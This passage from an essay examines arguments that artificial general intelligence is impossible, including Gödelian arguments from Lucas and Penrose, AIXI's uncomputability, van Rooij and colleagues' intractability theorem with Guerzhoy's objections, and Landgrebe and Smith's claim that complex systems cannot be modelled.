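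A more worrying possibility is that generalists are far worse than specialists. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from 2014, illustrates this with a toy model. An AI gets scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. An all-rounder with scores of 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000, while a social specialist with 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, it makes more sense to build the specialist. Joining two specialists might not help if their parts work together badly. In the post's example, combining the social specialist with a spatial one gives scores of only 21, 21 and 5, or a power of 2,205, less than either had alone.

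The post's numbers are invented, and its author still thought general intelligence was possible. One commenter asked how, if specialising a general intelligence is such a poor method, humans mastered chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any species specialised for them. The author replied that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot. This is plausible, but it suggests that even modest generality is very useful.

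The post also argued that people should have become less confident that general intelligence was feasible, because researchers since 1956 had made great progress on narrow tasks and very little on general intelligence. That was a reasonable argument in 2014, but the trend has since reversed. Goldblum and colleagues describe how engineers first replaced hand-designed methods for particular tasks with neural networks, using different designs for different kinds of data, and then increasingly used transformers for images, speech and text.

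A design that can learn many tasks may still produce only specialised systems, because engineers could train a separate transformer for each task. Language models come closer to being a single general system, since people use the same model to write letters, translate texts and write computer programs. Specialised models could still be cheaper. Goldfeder and colleagues expect buyers to neglect models that cost too much or aren't accurate enough in the field that matters to them, and a firm that only wants software to read invoices has little reason to pay for anything else. This might slow the spread of general systems, but it is no reason to think nobody can build one.

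### Do the trade-offs of evolution apply to machines?

Erik Hoel made the case from biology in *Superintelligence is a free lunch* (2017). He proposed a broader "No Free Lunch principle": whatever adapts an organism or a network to one purpose handicaps it for another. He did not want to rely on the theorems themselves, because they give impossible worlds as much weight as likely ones. No organism could be the fittest in every environment, he argued, since it would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Similarly, he argued that no single brain or network could play perfect Go, factor enormous numbers, bluff at poker and tell a funny story, and that a system that did fairly well at everything would lose to specialists in each field. He also cited experiments by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across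 a whole selection of video games.

Hoel's superorganism is impossible because it would have to be the best everywhere. Being good enough in most places is a much lower standard, and people come close to it. They can't survive unprotected at a deep-sea vent, but they can build a submarine.

A blog post written in reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, accepts that human intelligence involves trade-offs but traces most of them to biology. A larger brain uses more energy and has to fit through the birth canal. The nerve cells of the human cortex could not be much smaller without starting to fire at random. Evolution also selected for reproduction, which often depends more on being liked than on being right. Engineers face none of these constraints. Software may also be able to switch between ways of thinking as the task requires, so a trade-off between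 creativity and memory, for example, would only be temporary.

The post also cites as evidence that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. If mental abilities competed with each other, one might expect the opposite. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because good health or schooling could raise all of a person's abilities at once even if the brain's design involved many compromises. Machines have costs too, since a bigger model needs more chips and electricity for every answer. But those costs have nothing to do with birth canals or nerve cells, so the limits of the human brain are a poor guide to how big a model can get before its costs become prohibitive.

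Hoel later added a note to his essay in which he stood by his principle and still considered true superintelligence impossible. But he acknowledged that single systems could now do very well across multiple tasks, and he expected to see human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime.

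## Arguments from uncomputability and intractability

The no-free-lunch theorems compare learners with one another, so they cannot show that a task is beyond all computers. Some results in the theory of computation do show this, and some critics of AI have used them to argue that machines cannot think as people do, or cannot learn to. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts such arguments into three claims: that a task is uncomputable, that it is computable but intractable, or that a fast program for it exists but no learner could find it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many doubts about language models amount to the third claim, even when they sound stronger.

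### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a program can check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved.

A version with programs shows why. If the system is called *F*, one can write a program *P* that goes through *F*'s proofs one by one and stops only if it finds a proof of the statement "*P* never stops". (*P* can refer to itself because programs can contain their own descriptions.) If *F* proved that *P* never stops, *P* would find the proof and stop. *F* could then also prove that *P* stops, because following a finite run takes only basic arithmetic, so *F* would be inconsistent. If *F* is consistent, it therefore has no such proof, *P* searches forever,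 and "*P* never stops" is a true statement that *F* cannot prove.

Gödel also showed that a consistent *F* cannot prove its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph can be formalized in *F*, so *F* proves "if *F* is consistent, *P* never stops". If *F* could also prove its own consistency, it would prove that *P* never stops, which a consistent *F* cannot do.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines:

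1. Any machine that does mathematics proves exactly the theorems of some formal system *F*.
2. If *F* is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it cannot prove its Gödel statement ("*P* never stops").
3. A human mathematician can see that this statement is true.
4. So the mathematician is not that machine. The same reasoning works for every other machine, so minds are not machines.

Premise 2 is Gödel's theorem, but premise 3 is doubtful. The mathematician has only proved that the statement is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* proves that as well. To get further than *F*, the mathematician must know that *F* is consistent. That may be reasonable to believe of a textbook system, but Lucas needs it for a system that matches everything a human mathematician can prove, and nobody knows what that system would look like or whether it is consistent. Hilary Putnam had already made this objection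 to arguments of this type in 1960. Experts can be wrong about far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, trusted his own axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.

Lucas anticipated the objection that people are inconsistent. He replied that any statement follows from a contradiction, whereas people who notice they have contradicted themselves retract something. But a program can also retract statements. If it sometimes makes mistakes and corrects them later, it is not a consistent formal system, and Gödel's theorem does not limit which true statements it may assert.

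Alan Turing had replied to Lucas's argument eleven years before Lucas published it, in the 1950 essay that introduced the Turing test. He accepted that for any particular machine there are questions it will answer wrongly or not at all, but wrote that people had only claimed, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He also pointed out that people often give wrong answers, and that beating one machine does not mean beating them all, since another might have answered correctly. Lucas thought it was enough to beat whichever machine his opponent put forward as a copy of the mind, but he could only do that if he could always tell whether the machine was consistent.

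People also have blind spots of this sort. C. H. Whiteley suggested in 1962 that Lucas consider a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so if he is consistent, the sentence is true and everyone except him can say so. This limit would not lead anyone to conclude that Lucas is less intelligent than his readers.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematical insight depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate, and he looked for them in a future theory of quantum gravity. His 1994 version was meant to avoid the problem of consistency. Roughly, suppose that I am the system *F*, and that I know my methods of proof lead only to truths. Then I also know that *F*, together with the assumption that I am *F*,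 leads only to truths. I can therefore see that the Gödel statement of this enlarged system is true, although the system cannot prove it, so I am not *F*.

David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that a reasoner knows its own methods to be sound, and that it arises whether or not the reasoner is a machine. Löb's theorem is a related result about formal systems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy informally summarize as saying that a consistent system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. Mathematicians may well be right to trust their methods, but Penrose's argument requires a kind of certainty that nobody has shown they have.

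If Penrose were right, his argument would apply to computers but not to brains, unlike most alleged limits. Even so, it would not rule out every artificial mind. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that human thought may be computation in some sense, just not the kind a Turing machine can do. Engineers could then try to build devices that use the same physics as the brain.

It is also unclear what practical work its Gödel statement would prevent a machine from doing. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has a Gödel statement if its logic is consistent, but mathematicians still find it useful.

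### AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run

Marcus Hutter, who later devised the measure of universal intelligence with Shane Legg, described an ideal agent called AIXI in 2000. It knows nothing about its surroundings at first, but it has unlimited computing power. Before each action, it considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that do not fit what has happened so far. It then gives every possible plan a value:

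value of plan π = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × *R*(*q*, π), summed over every program *q* that fits the history

Here ℓ(*q*) is the length of program *q* in bits, and *R*(*q*, π) is the total future reward, up to a fixed horizon, if *q* is the real environment and the agent follows plan π. A plan may depend on what the agent sees along the way. AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest value, observes the result and plans again.

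Suppose AIXI faces a machine with two buttons and has pressed the left one three times, getting a coin each time. To keep things simple, assume only two programs fit this history. The first is 10 bits long and describes a machine whose left button always pays a coin and whose right button never does. The second is 14 bits long and describes a machine whose left button pays three times, after which only the right one pays. The first program gets 2⁴ = 16 times as much weight because it is 4 bits shorter, so the expected payoff of the next press is 16/17 of a coin for the left button and 1/17 for the right. If AIXI plans only one step ahead, it presses the left button again.

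No agent can score higher than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure, which uses the same kind of weights. This suggests an argument against AGI:

1. A generally intelligent machine must do well across all computable environments.
2. AIXI is the agent that does this best.
3. AIXI is uncomputable.
4. So no computer can be generally intelligent.

Premise 3 is correct. To calculate the value of a plan, AIXI has to identify the programs that reproduce its history. Some programs run for a long time before they produce anything and others run forever, and by Turing's theorem no algorithm can always distinguish the two. A computer could improve its estimates by running more programs for longer, but it could never determine how large the remaining error was.

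The conclusion doesn't follow, though, because a machine can do well without being the best possible. Premise 1 also requires more than human-like generality. People fall short of AIXI too, since they don't compare every program that fits their experience before making a decision.

Hutter also described a computable version, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps. It is still intractable, because it needs roughly *t* × 2ˡ steps per action, and with *l* = 1,000 that is more than any computer could ever perform.

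However, some approximations need much less computation. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published one that considers a restricted class of models and samples possible futures instead of checking them all. It learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by playing, without knowing the rules in advance. This is a long way from human-level intelligence, but it shows that a program can fall far short of AIXI and still learn several different tasks. The proof that AIXI is uncomputable does not establish how good such programs can get.

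### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

An argument about human-level intelligence would be stronger than one about an ideal that people don't reach either. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is intrinsically computationally intractable". Unlike Penrose, they assume that human thought is a form of ordinary computation, so the right program exists, but they argue that engineers could not find it by machine learning in any realistic time.

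Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case of size *n* in about *n*ᶜ steps or fewer, for some fixed number *c*. An algorithm that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps for a case of size 100. For a case of the same size, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second.

The argument goes as follows:

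1. To build human-like AI by machine learning, an engineer has to solve a problem called AI-by-Learning.
2. AI-by-Learning is intractable, even under ideal conditions. (Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, their imaginary engineer.)
3. Real engineers work under worse conditions than Dr. Ingenia.
4. So nobody will build human-like AI by machine learning in the foreseeable future, and systems that look human-like are only "decoys".

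In AI-by-Learning, Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in that situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

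Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The program must pick a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If 256 out of 1,024 behaviours would be human-like in each situation, chance is 25%, and with ε = 1% a program that is right 26% of the time is good enough. Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only with some probability δ(*n*). Both δ and ε can be small, but as *n* grows they must not shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*.

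She also has error-free examples, can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues allow the programs to be fast, so the difficulty lies in finding the right one rather than in running it.

### How the proof works

The proof links AI-by-Learning to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with human behaviour. Someone supplies examples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, and guarantees that one of two things is true:

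- Some fast program of at most *k* bits always predicts *y* correctly from *x*.
- No program of at most *k* bits, fast or slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The problem is to say which. In the second case, hardly anything beats a coin toss. With *c* = 1/2 and *n* = 10,000, the possible advantage is 1/2¹⁰⁰. One might expect it to be easy to tell perfect prediction from almost none, but Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 results imply that this is intractable. The trouble is that there may be a perfect program that nobody can find. (Strictly speaking, results like this rest on an unproved assumption, that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are slow to solve. Most computer scientists believe it.)

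Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the human behaviour, set *K* = *k*, and give *M* the examples.
3. Run *M* many times. Each run produces a program that may or may not predict well.
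4. Test all these programs on new examples and keep the best.
5. If it clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

This procedure almost always gives the right answer. If there is a perfect program, every run of *M* has some chance of finding a program that beats 50%. Even if that chance is only 1%, the probability that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If no program can do better than guessing, all the programs will score close to 50% on a large enough test. With a million new examples, luck would rarely move a score by more than 0.2 percentage points.

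The whole procedure is fast if *M* is fast. Since no fast procedure can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, the method *M* does not exist.

### Whose behaviour is it?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to step 2. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a fast program can sample. *M* only has to learn from examples of human behaviour, so there is no reason to expect it to work on those other distributions. For example, a method that learns very well how people talk could still be unable to break codes.

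The proof does work if *M* must be able to learn from every such distribution, and Guerzhoy quotes the paper's appendix as requiring success "regardless of the distribution". But AI-by-Learning then means learning anything that a fast program can generate, not just human behaviour, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no learner can do that. So the argument uses "AI-by-Learning" in two senses. Nobody has proved premise 2 if *D* is human behaviour, and premise 1 is false if *D* can be anything, because an engineer who wants human-like AI does not need a system that can learn everything.

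To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to tasks other than reproducing human behaviour. The proof assumes nothing about *D* except that a fast program can sample it, so the same reasoning would show that computers cannot feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test collection. They have done so since 2012. Guerzhoy also considers a simpler task, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A single artificial neuron can do this by adding up the pixel values and comparing the total with a threshold, and the rule is easy to learn from examples.

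Van Rooij and colleagues say that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Guerzhoy replies that although they made her task easier in some ways, they may have made it harder in another by requiring her to cope with every distribution. If so, the theorem doesn't necessarily give a lower bound.

### Worst cases and typical cases

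Intractability proofs normally concern the worst case. They show that no fast algorithm solves every instance of a problem, but many instances may still be easy.

Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability (SAT), a standard case of a problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable. An instance is a list of conditions such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. But SAT is easy if every condition mentions only two letters. Given the condition "*a* is true or *b* is true", making *a* false forces *b* to be true, which may force a value on *c*, and so on. A program can follow these chains until it finds a contradiction or shows that there is none. So we can't tell whether a particular list is hard from knowing that SAT is hard in general.

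Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. Chess players follow the rules, speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences, and the scenes people look at have patterns. A learner whose inductive bias suits these patterns might succeed where a learner without such a bias would fail.

Worst-case results can't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and some problems seem to be hard even in typical cases. For example, nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover two large, randomly chosen prime numbers from their product, and much of modern encryption depends on this. Guerzhoy does not prove that human behaviour is learnable or that AGI is possible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. He doesn't rule out a better proof of intractability, but such a proof would need a precise mathematical description of human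 behaviour and would have to deal with learners whose bias suits that behaviour.

One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble information. For example, someone with a pencil can encrypt a message using a secret key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But another person couldn't either, so this failure wouldn't make the learner less human-like. The task may become much easier if the data include the key and the intermediate steps. Guerzhoy also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use known ones, for which computer code already exists.

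Another difficulty for this repair is that the theorem only requires the program to beat chance slightly across all situations, so the program could fail on every encrypted message and still pass. English text shows how little this requires. Suppose the situation is a passage, the behaviour is the next word, and 50 out of 50,000 words would be natural at each point, so that chance is 0.1%. About one word in twenty of ordinary English is "the", so a program that always answers "the" would match the writer's word about 5% of the time, fifty times the rate expected by chance.

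Van Rooij and colleagues write that the AIs produced in practice "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". This is wrong for word prediction, where even a one-line program that always guesses "the" meets the standard, though meeting it does not make the program human-like. They could fairly answer that predicting words is only a small part of human behaviour, and that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex. But "the" does not become rarer as the passage gets longer, so they would have to show that other kinds of behaviour do become unlearnable.

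### Children, evolution and unhuman machines

The proof does not depend on Dr. Ingenia's method, so if it applied to human behaviour, it should also apply to children, who learn from a limited number of examples to speak and act like the people around them. An inductive bias inherited from evolution may explain how they do this, but if so, the theorem does not rule out a machine with an equally good bias.

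Guerzhoy (2026) makes a related argument about evolution. If no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident, or the problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable are in fact tractable. This is a good reply to the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable, but a weaker reply to the claim about learning from examples, because evolution did not work by copying existing humans. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet, so its success does not show that engineers can do the same with a reasonable amount of time and resources.

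Premise 1 also assumes that a human-level machine must behave like a human. Chess programs win with moves that no person would choose. A machine that did all the cognitive work people do would be an AGI by most definitions, even if it were a poor imitation of a person. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" together, but the theorem is only about matching the behaviours in *D*, so it doesn't directly apply to a system that learns by trial and error which of its answers are correct.

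### How the theorem's authors have defended it

One defence is that *D* is not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate the examples. According to Guerzhoy, the paper and a social media post by van Rooij both suggest that this restriction is significant. The defence has some force. If human thought is a fast computation, human behaviour belongs to the class of distributions that fast programs can generate, and the theorem shows that belonging to this class is not enough to make something learnable. But as Guerzhoy points out, the class also contains vast numbers of distributions that no human would produce, and the hard cases may all be among those.

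Van Rooij also stated the result more cautiously in a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language studies. She presented it as showing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is closer to what the proof supports, since the right assumptions could make the task feasible. However, it leaves out the assumptions that matter most, which are about the behaviour to be learned.

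Later papers from the group return to the stronger claim. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026, presents the intractability of human-level AI as an established result and predicts that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. Its main text does not discuss the choice of distribution. Even if the theorem applied, it would not justify this prediction, because it describes how the difficulty grows with *n* but does not establish how great it is for situations of the size that people actually deal with.

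As part of a wider defense of a view of cognitive science, van Rooij and colleagues criticize what they call "makeism", the belief that researchers can rebuild cognition in a computer and that doing so would explain it. In *Modern Alchemy* (2025), Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij develop this criticism by comparing attempts to reverse-engineer the mind with Europe's search for the secret of Chinese porcelain, which they describe as a search through a combinatorially complex space of ingredients and methods. Johann Böttger, an alchemist, produced true porcelain in Saxony in 1708, about four centuries after it was invented in China.

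They use the story to argue that scientists wrongly treat the mind as a substance, and they may be right that a successful copy would not explain how the original works. But the story also shows that people can succeed in a huge search without trying every combination, if they learn enough to narrow it down. Later in the century, a British potter used bone ash and a different recipe from the Chinese one to make porcelain that was whiter and more translucent than the other kinds.

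The theorem does refute one argument that some people make for AGI, which is that enough data will teach a general-purpose learner anything, so a learner with enough examples of human behaviour is bound to reach human level eventually. No learner can feasibly learn everything that a fast program can generate, so anyone who makes this argument needs evidence that human behaviour is among the learnable cases. Van Rooij and colleagues go further and say that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a fast procedure that provably finds it. That is a reasonable demand of someone who claims certainty, but a forecaster who thinks AGI is merely likely doesn't need a proof, just as a drug company doesn't need a guaranteed procedure for discovering drugs before it invests in research.

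The 2026 article also gives a reason for doubt that does not depend on the theorem. Researchers have analysed many computational models of abilities such as planning, reasoning and communication. According to the article, the models found so far are either tractable but limited to a narrow range of inputs, or general but intractable. This is a gap in the science of the mind, but it is weaker evidence about engineering, because people often build things that work before they can explain them. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

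## The argument that living systems cannot be modelled

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program with human-level intelligence exists and argue that nobody could find it by machine learning. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that intelligence comes from living systems that no mathematics can describe well enough, so no computer will ever have it. They think engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends it against critics.

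### Logic systems and complex systems

Slightly shortened, the book's argument is this:

1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
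5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

In Landgrebe and Smith's sense, a complex system draws energy from outside, its parts change and take on new roles, and it has no fixed boundary or stable set of possible states. A watch may have hundreds of parts, but equations capture its behaviour, so they call it a "logic system" instead. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, gives the weather and the stock market as examples of complex systems, and Landgrebe and Smith also include every organism.

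They distinguish what today's technology can't do, what the laws of physics forbid and what mathematics rules out. They place AGI in the last group, along with an algorithm that decides whether any given program will stop, so their objection isn't that computers are too slow. They hold that the mind is entirely physical, but that nobody can write down the equations for it. Unlike Penrose, they don't appeal to undiscovered physics.

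### Averages that mislead

The formal core of the argument is that complex systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if, roughly, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at every possible case at once. For a quantity *X* that changes over time, this means that

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* grows

The left side is the average over time in a single run, and E[*X*] is the average over all possible runs. Rolling a die is ergodic in this sense. One person who rolls it 6,000 times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll it once each.

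Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average amount of money across all players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, or a loss of about 5%.

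Suppose everyone starts with 100 euros. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 euros. The average is 110.25 euros, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about 13,000 euros, while someone with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents left. About 86% of players are worse off than when they started, and a few extremely lucky ones account for the high average.

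The gamble shows how badly an average can mislead, but a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely, so it is not evidence that non-ergodic processes can't be modelled mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems.

Ergodicity is different from predictability. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one with two heads and the other with two tails, and tosses it forever. Across all possible runs, half the tosses are heads, but any single run is all heads or all tails. The process is therefore non-ergodic, yet anyone who has seen one toss can predict the rest. Tosses of a fair coin are ergodic but unpredictable. If living systems cannot be modelled, the reason must be something more than non-ergodicity, such as the way their parts and boundaries keep changing.

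### Learning from a distribution that will not hold still

A learner adjusts its weights to reduce its average error in training:

average training error = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's answer to training case *xᵢ*, *yᵢ* is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. With enough training cases, this average is a good guide to the error on new cases, provided the new cases come from the training distribution. The guarantee that Goldblum and colleagues calculated for their networks depends on the same condition.

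Landgrebe and Smith argue that the condition never holds for human intelligence or for the environment in which people use it. In their view, both keep changing, so the cases a machine handles in use always differ from its training distribution, and a low training error "provides no guarantee as to future performance". Conversation is one of their main examples, because each remark changes the context for the next. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) quotes their book as saying that the data come from a "constantly changing, evasive distribution".

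They are right about the guarantee, but a system without one may still work well. The effect of a distribution shift depends on its size. Suppose a system gets 5% of cases from its training distribution wrong, and that in use 90% of its cases come from that distribution and 10% are of a new kind. Even if it fails on every new case, its total error is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. Nobody can prove in advance that only 10% of cases will be new, but this is Hume's problem of induction, which doctors and engineers face too.

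A machine can also keep learning. If prices rise by 1% a month, the program that estimated flats at 5,000 euros per square metre will give estimates about 11% too low after a year without further learning. If it relearns the price every month from the latest sales, its estimates will be only about 1% too low, even though its training data are always out of date. It would still fail to anticipate a sudden crash, as would most human buyers.

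### Two objections and their replies

One objection to the argument comes from the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved for neural networks around 1989. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some network with a single layer of neurons between its inputs and its output stays within that margin everywhere. Loosely, each neuron can add a small step at a chosen point, and enough steps can follow any smooth curve. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, from what someone perceives to what they do, then some network can imitate it as closely as we like.

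Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem only establishes that suitable weights exist, and that training on a limited amount of data may never find them. This is correct, and close to van Rooij and colleagues' point. Landgrebe and Smith add that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded ranges, whereas the situations people face are open-ended, and that intelligent behaviour may not be a stable function.

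The last point is weaker. A shopkeeper answers "Are you open?" differently at noon and at midnight, but if the time is one of the inputs, the function is stable again. Everything that has happened to a person so far could be included in the same way. No engineer could list all of that, which supports the view that the function is hard to learn, but not that it doesn't exist.

The other objection comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, an idea now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Ordinary computers can't perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he described a quantum computer that could. Brains are finite physical systems, so if the principle is true, such a computer could simulate a brain.

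Landgrebe and Smith give three replies:

- The principle is a conjecture, and existing physics gives only incomplete models of nature.
- To simulate a brain, one would need the equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure these.
- Even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce a single course of events. It would not predict what happens in an open environment.

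The first reply is fair, and Astral Codex Ten's reviewer also regards the question as open. The second is a strong argument against copying a particular person's brain particle by particle, but few AI researchers are trying to do that. The third is too large a concession. A person's life is also a single course of events, and people can't predict their environment either. If a simulated brain learned, talked and worked as its original did, it would be an AGI by any ordinary definition, even if it forecast the future badly.

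### Has anyone proved that complex systems defy mathematics?

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) objects that the book shows at most that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully. Turing proved his result by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that the program in question exists, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. The book argues that a solution would require discoveries more far-reaching than calculus, and that eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Their pessimism is some evidence, but Rapaport points out that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus.

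He also observes that the book almost defines complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to predict. On that definition, premise 4 is trivially true, but premise 5 needs a proof, because one can't call the brain complex without first showing that nobody can model it that well.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that their thesis is compatible with simulation being possible in principle, and that the models are unobtainable "in-practice". This claim is easier to defend but weaker than the mathematical impossibility they announced in the book. It makes AGI depend on what people manage to discover, so it doesn't support their conclusion that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

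There is good evidence that organisms are very hard to model. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer mentions the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all the connections between them and still can't model the worm's behaviour. But programs can beat every human at chess even though no one can emulate a worm, so emulating organisms is not necessary for every kind of intelligence.

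### Must a machine model everything it deals with?

This makes premise 2 doubtful. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its inner workings, from simulating it, which only means producing the same results. An AGI has to come within the range of human abilities, but it doesn't have to work like any particular brain. He compares the argument to saying that people can't reach the moon because a ladder is the only way there and no ladder is long enough. It's true that no ladder is long enough, but a ladder isn't the only way, since people went by rocket.

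Engineers often build things that they can't fully analyse. According to Rapaport, the book's own examples of complex systems include steam engines, which were pumping water out of mines more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics.

A machine can also cope with surroundings that it has no model of. A thermostat can't predict the weather or who will open a window, but it keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting the error. Most human tasks require much more foresight than this.

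Landgrebe and Smith want more than this of an AGI. On self-driving cars, for example, Rapaport quotes them as asking for the sort of reliability a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers don't meet that standard, and he suggests counting serious accidents instead, so that a car would be good enough if it had fewer than human drivers do, even if some were of a kind people never cause.

Rapaport takes their demand for "adequate" models to be a demand for perfect ones, which may be too harsh a reading. Simon understands an adequate model as one whose predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand. That is a reasonable standard, but it means that whether a system can be modelled depends on the task. A hurricane model that is too crude to predict the street where the storm will come ashore may still be good enough for deciding which towns to evacuate.

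Simon points out that meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do, even if it is impossible to predict exactly where one particular hurricane will go. Likewise, it may be possible to build a new mind of the same general kind as a person's, even if copying a particular person's mind is impossible. He claims only that the argument doesn't rule this out.

### How do brains manage?

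Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But they also believe that brains are purely physical. So at least one kind of physical system copes with a complex world without being given a mathematical model of it.

Defenders of the argument would answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can only run mathematical models. This is true in the sense that engineers can write down every calculation a neural network performs, but those equations describe the network, not the world it deals with. A few lines of mathematics also completely describe a thermostat, which still regulates a room's temperature in weather that no equation predicts exactly. The argument works only if a computer needs an adequate model of its whole environment before it can act well there, and people act well without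 one.

Simon doubts that people cope as well as the argument assumes. Individuals don't cope particularly well with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and their best tools for hurricanes are flawed computer models. If using rough approximations counts as coping, a machine may be able to cope too, and if it doesn't, people don't cope either.

The book's defenders could still claim that only a complex system can be intelligent, whatever models it uses. Simon replies that computers can already run processes with many of the listed features. For instance, training a neural network is non-ergodic, because its weights keep changing and it can get stuck in one of many different solutions. Non-ergodicity is therefore not unique to living things, though this doesn't show that such networks will match people. If no digital system qualifies, engineers might still use living nerve cells, which researchers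 can already grow into small programmable assemblies.

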